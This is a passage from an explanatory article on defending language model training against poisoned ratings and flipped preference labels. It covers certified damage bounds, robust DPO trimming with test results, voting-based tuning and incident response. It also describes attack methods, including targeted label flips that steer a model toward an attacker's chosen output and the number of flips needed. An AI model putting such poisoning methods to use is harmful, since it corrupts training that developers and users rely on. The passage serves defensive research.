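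In their setting, the model updates its parameters $\theta$ after each example, and each example has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of being poisoned. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the damage at parameters $\theta$, and $\theta'$ for the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda$, the long-run average damage is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

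where $z$ is the poisoned example. The proof uses the fact that the rises and falls of $\lambda$ cancel out in the long run. Adding its expected change therefore doesn't alter the average, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The difficulty is finding a $\lambda$ that makes the bound tight and easy to compute.

In the restaurant example from the previous section, honest ratings average 3.5 stars out of five, and 10% of ratings come from the owner's friends. Let $\theta$ be a running average minus 3.5, where the average moves a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new rating, and let the damage be $\theta$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the terms in $\theta$ cancel and the bound is $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$ stars. The friends can therefore raise the long-run average to at most 3.65, even if they watch it constantly and time every rating.

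Bose and colleagues worked out usable certificates for a model that estimates an average and for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. They used the certificates to choose training settings that balance accuracy against worst-case damage, then tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1–5% of the examples poisoned. None of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified maximum.

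Bose and colleagues also applied the method to a reward model for helpfulness and correctness. BERT, an older language model, turned each prompt and answer into a fixed list of features, and only the linear layer on top was trained. In a modern reward model, the features also change during training, which the proof doesn't cover. They leave deep models to future work. A certificate also applies only to the damage measure the developer chose. For example, average error over all topics could stay low even if the model gives the attacker's answer every time on one topic.

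### Preference tuning that tolerates flipped labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar limit for DPO. It assumes that an attacker has flipped at most $K$ of $N$ labels and that the model is *log-linear*, meaning it scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

In the rice example in the first section, the honest and flipped labels pushed the scores in opposite directions with strengths of 0.31 and 0.69. These strengths always add up to one. In a log-linear model, flipping label $i$ therefore changes the gradient by the same amount throughout training, $\beta v_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features and $\beta$ is a DPO setting. The developer can calculate the size of this change, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, before training and without knowing which labels are false.

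The method removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, whether or not they look suspicious. The gradient then differs from the one on the full clean data by at most

$$B + \frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K},$$

where $B$ is the error that comes from discarding useful pairs, and $s_{(K+1)}$ is the largest impact among the pairs that remain. A softer version gives the high-impact pairs less weight instead of removing them.

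Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They used KL divergence to measure how much each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean labels (zero means no difference).

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
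| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well against flips of the highest-impact pairs because it removed every one of them. But it made the targeted attack, which steers the model towards a chosen result, slightly more effective. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs in that attack and also discarded honest pairs that opposed it. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model helped considerably. The correction for random errors did best on random flips and worst on targeted ones, so a method that handles careless raters well can work poorly against attackers.

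These defences may not be worthwhile against small campaigns. On all three datasets tested, the penalty moved the model further from the clean result than the attack did when only 5% of labels were flipped. The penalty would probably do more harm than good by this measure at the 0.1% in the million-rating example. The developer also has to guess $K$. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, but training loses more honest data when it is too high.

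The guarantee can be very loose. To get from gradients to the trained model, the proof divides the bound by the loss curvature in the direction that the data constrain least. If an attacker flips 1,000 of a million labels of equal impact, and the model uses the experiment's 384 features, the attack term alone allows the model's preference between two answers to move from 50% to at least 82%. The proof cannot rule out a shift of this size, though this is not a forecast, and the bound gets looser as the number of features grows.

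In a larger chat model, the effect of a flip also changes as the model learns. Yang and colleagues tested their method on a very small neural network, for which they have no guarantee. When 30% of labels were flipped, trimming with the penalty reduced the deviation from 0.213 to 0.115, and recalculating the impacts every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. Trimming without the penalty again made things worse. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who adds new prompts and ratings, as a chatbot user would, because it assumes that the attacker only flips labels on existing pairs.

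*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), shows that a few well-chosen flips can move a log-linear model close to an attacker's target. In a test with 50 pairs, the attacker found the seven flips needed, and the retrained model ended up at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean model. Another test used ten flips among 401 pairs. Both datasets were small, with fairly high shares of poison, and the researchers chose targets they knew were reachable. An attacker would also need to read all the preference data, so the result applies more to insiders than to ordinary users.

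The attack paper also proves when such an attack is impossible. Let $G$ be the size of the total push that the clean data exert against the attacker's target. One flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of this push, so the attacker needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $G = 40$, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. The push grows with the number of honest labels that oppose the target, so collecting more such labels on sensitive topics raises the number of flips required.

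### Letting users choose only between whole models

A more drastic way to limit harm is to stop training on individual ratings. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2025) describes a method that makes a small random change to a model, compares the new version with the old one by a vote across all the data or users, and uses only the result to choose the next change. After 150 rounds, the model has received 150 yes-or-no decisions, about as much information as 19 characters of text. That leaves little room for an attacker to teach it a detailed false claim.

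They also prove a limit on poisoning. If $s$ people vote in each of $b$ rounds and an attacker can change $m$ votes per round, the probability that the final model differs is at most

$$\frac{b\,(2m+1)}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

With 150 rounds of a million votes each, the formula allows up to an 18% chance that one bad vote per round leads to a different model. With eight bad votes per round, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Keeping the limit at 5% with 100 bad votes per round would require about 58 billion votes in each round. The bound is this weak because it has to cover rounds where the vote is almost tied. In those rounds the two versions may be about equally good, so a different model isn't necessarily a harmful one.

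The method can modestly improve large models. In one experiment, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems from 54.4% to 60.0%. Those problems have known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with users' votes. The method could be a useful final adjustment for a developer with many users, but it would lose most of the detail that makes feedback worth collecting.

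### Responding to a suspected campaign

When a developer suspects that a campaign has changed its model, it should first stop training on new ratings but keep storing them. It should also save the current model, the filter settings and the list of training examples, and pause routine deletion where the law and its promises to users allow. It shouldn't block the suspected accounts yet, because their next ratings may reveal the campaign's goal and which other accounts are involved.

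The developer then restores an earlier model. Until the rollback is complete, it can change the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It should restore the latest version that answers normally on the affected topic. At Cursor's pace of about 33 checkpoints a week, a developer can find the first bad checkpoint in a week's worth with about six tests, by testing the middle one and discarding half the range each time. If a slow campaign has no clear starting point, the developer should go back further. It also has to reapply any security fixes made after the restored version.

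While a safe model is in use, staff have time to trace the cause using text search, account checks and influence scores. They should first train a trial model without the recent feedback, because if it behaves just as badly, removing ratings won't help.

The developer should move suspect labels out of the training set but keep them, since some will turn out to be honest. Tracing will miss some poisoned labels. Suppose it finds 180 of the 200 poisoned labels on a question that has only six honest ones. The remaining 20 make up 77% of the labels, but adding 60 labels from trusted experts would reduce their share to 23%. When a question has so few honest labels, it may be simpler to drop all the user labels and rely on the experts.

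Retraining starts from a checkpoint that predates the first suspect label and uses the full mixture of data intended for the new model. Testers then ask about the topic in many ways and compare the answers with those of the restored model. If 150 varied questions produce no bad answers, the true rate of bad answers is probably below 2%. Testers should also check related topics, where the campaign may have had effects that nobody reported.

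If the new model passes, the developer can release it and gradually let the frozen feedback back into training, starting with long-standing accounts and well-covered topics. The developer can also add the removed ratings to the next planted-poison test to make it more realistic, because real attackers wrote them and the old filter let them through.
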